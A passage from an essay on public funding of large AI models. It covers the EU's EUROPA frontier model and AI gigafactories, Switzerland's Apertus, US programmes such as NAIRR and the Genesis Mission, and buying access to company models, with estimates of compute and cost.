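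The concern about national independence is that a foreign company or government could withdraw a model that hospitals, ministries or laboratories depend on. Private ownership at home only partly addresses this, because a domestic company can be sold abroad. The Canadian company Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026, and AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* argues that such takeovers are likely because investors have an interest in selling. It adds that private companies concentrate on the most profitable languages.

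A public model could also limit the leading companies' power by giving users an alternative if those companies raise prices or refuse certain customers. The model would have to be good enough for people to switch to it, and the French company Mistral shows how hard that is. Its trillion-parameter Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in October 2026, but it scored 38 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind open Chinese models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

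### The European Union's frontier model

The EU is paying for a large model directly. In February 2026 it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build the model, which is to cover all 24 official EU languages. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) associates 400 billion parameters with the world's most advanced systems.

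The EU's minimum size is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. EUROPA plans a mixture of experts, and DeepSeek-V3, another mixture of experts, was already well above the minimum at the end of 2024. Size is easy to verify, but loss or performance on hard tasks would have been a better measure of whether the model is at the frontier.

The winner gets up to 2.5 percent of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, for one year, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. If we assume that EuroHPC's machines together match 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the prize would be equivalent to 1,500 chips for a year. Josh You's figures for large training runs imply about 10^22 operations per chip per year, so EUROPA could use about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. That is large by academic standards and about a seventh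 of the upper limit for most Claude models of 2026.

AI Central interprets the choice of a single winner as a bet that frontier ability requires concentrating enough computing to cross a threshold, and notes that Europe has no fallback if EUROPA fails. If the EU did intend such a bet, the prize looks too small for it. The project is much easier to defend as a way to get an open model that works in Maltese and Estonian, and it could achieve that without any advance in reasoning.

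Smaller European projects already pursue that aim. OpenEuroLLM, which trains on several public supercomputers, has produced a 9-billion-parameter model and has also worked on a 32-billion-parameter one. The project promises in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* to release the data, code and test results, which scientists would need to study how reasoning changes with size.

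### The EU's gigafactories

The larger European commitment is to data centres. On 30 July 2026, the Commission opened bidding for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Four medium-sized ones would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three large ones at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The Commission hopes that up to €10 billion of public money will attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

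These sites would be big enough to train large models. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100s could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations in three months. The rules require an even split between training and using models. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* lists this requirement among bidders' complaints. Half the chips could still perform about 1.25 × 10^26 operations in that time, more than it took to train most Claude models of 2026, and newer chips could perform more.

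The funding is less certain than it sounds in the headline of The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The article gives the maximum EU contribution for each site.

| | Medium site | Large site | Total for four medium and three large sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money, phase one | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, phase two | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

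Only the €1 billion for phase one is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which politicians have not yet agreed. National governments are supposed to match both sums. The Commission estimated that each site would need at least €4 to 5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU's firm contribution to a large site is therefore at most 5 percent of the cost. The plan has also shrunk from the €20 billion of support that the Commission originally intended, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne. Česko zapojuje silné zbraně*.

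The European Commission initially expected four or five participants but received 77 proposals for 60 locations, according to Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible (ECO, *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026). Firm bids have been slower to appear. After receiving none, the Commission in October moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). EuroHPC JU (2026) then gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could complete their budget procedures. The deadline for large sites has since moved again, to 30 December (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*).

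Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable but said governments had asked for more time to arrange finance. Bidders told the news site Reporter, whose article Fakti.bg summarises, that few European firms want to rent computing power to train their own models. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Telia, Nokia and three partners are preparing a bid for sites around the Baltic.

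If the Commission makes its awards in early 2027 and the builders use the full 18 months they have after signing, the first gigafactories will open in the second half of 2028. That is more than three years after the EU announced the plan. Nobody can say how useful a 10^26 run will be by then. Better methods may let such a run produce abilities that now need far more compute, or companies may be so far ahead that few people want the resulting model.

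The gigafactories would also only partly reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware. Chips that Europe owns are harder to take away than access to a model in California, but Europe would still need its suppliers to agree to sell it more chips if it wanted to expand.

### Switzerland and the United States

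Switzerland has come closest to building the kind of public model that supporters want. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and published the parameters, training data and code. Training the larger version on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND rule. That much computing would cost about $10 million at DeepSeek-V3's rate. The developers used a supercomputer that Switzerland had already bought for science.

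Apertus took almost twice as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3 but was much weaker at mathematics. A public team can therefore train a fairly large model openly, on time and at modest cost, and still be far behind the best models because it lacks the leading companies' methods. This is discouraging for a funder hoping for a jump in reasoning, but Apertus is still useful to researchers who need to know exactly what data a model was trained on.

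The United States has mostly paid for access to AI resources. In 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) costing $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, with computing time, data and model access that other agencies and companies contributed. Unlike EUROPA's prize, which concentrates computing, the pilot has spread it across hundreds of research and teaching projects.

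In August 2025 the NSF also committed $75 million to open models for science at Ai2, and Nvidia added $77 million. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, the combined $152 million would pay for one training run of about 10^26 operations, with nothing left for staff or experiments. The project's strength is its team, whose earlier models other researchers already use.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, is broader. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, with AI agents and models for particular sciences. The department announced more than $320 million of early investments that December and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including leading AI companies. What the programme adds to private investment is mostly data, because no company has the national laboratories' decades of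 experimental results. This makes it a weak precedent for funding larger models, though a stronger one for governments contributing resources that only they have.

### Shared computing and bought access

Funders can take a middle course between building the largest model and leaving the field. The gigafactories are an example, since the EU and 18 member states will mostly buy computing time from sites that private consortia build and run. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes this joint purchase as a public anchor for much larger private investment. If private customers appear, the public gets the use of big machines for a fraction of their cost, but otherwise governments will be the main customer of data centres that the market did not want. Open Future criticises the scheme for using public money to guarantee demand.

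Shared computing lets its owners change their plans. The same chips can run 200 small models to study a threshold, one large model if the results are promising, or many attempts at open problems with a model that someone else trained. A grant for one named model size lacks this flexibility, and ARIA's experience suggests that a plan can become outdated in months.

Paying to use existing models is cheaper still. The £18 million that ARIA moved (about $24 million) would buy about 17,000 attempts at formal proof at $1,400 a problem, the highest spending limit for Aleph Prover on PutnamBench. Mathematicians could use such a fund to work on many open questions, and they would benefit from companies' scaling without paying for the training.

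Buying access to a company's model has limits that matter for science. The company can change or retire the model before anyone repeats an experiment, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and users normally can't see its parameters or training data. A government that spends enough could negotiate for the company to keep the same version available for several years, tell approved researchers the total and active parameters and training compute, and provide a smaller model trained with the same reinforcement learning. Researchers could then directly test what size adds to symbolic reasoning at the frontier by giving both models the same problems and the same inference budget, and the company would still have paid for the larger model.
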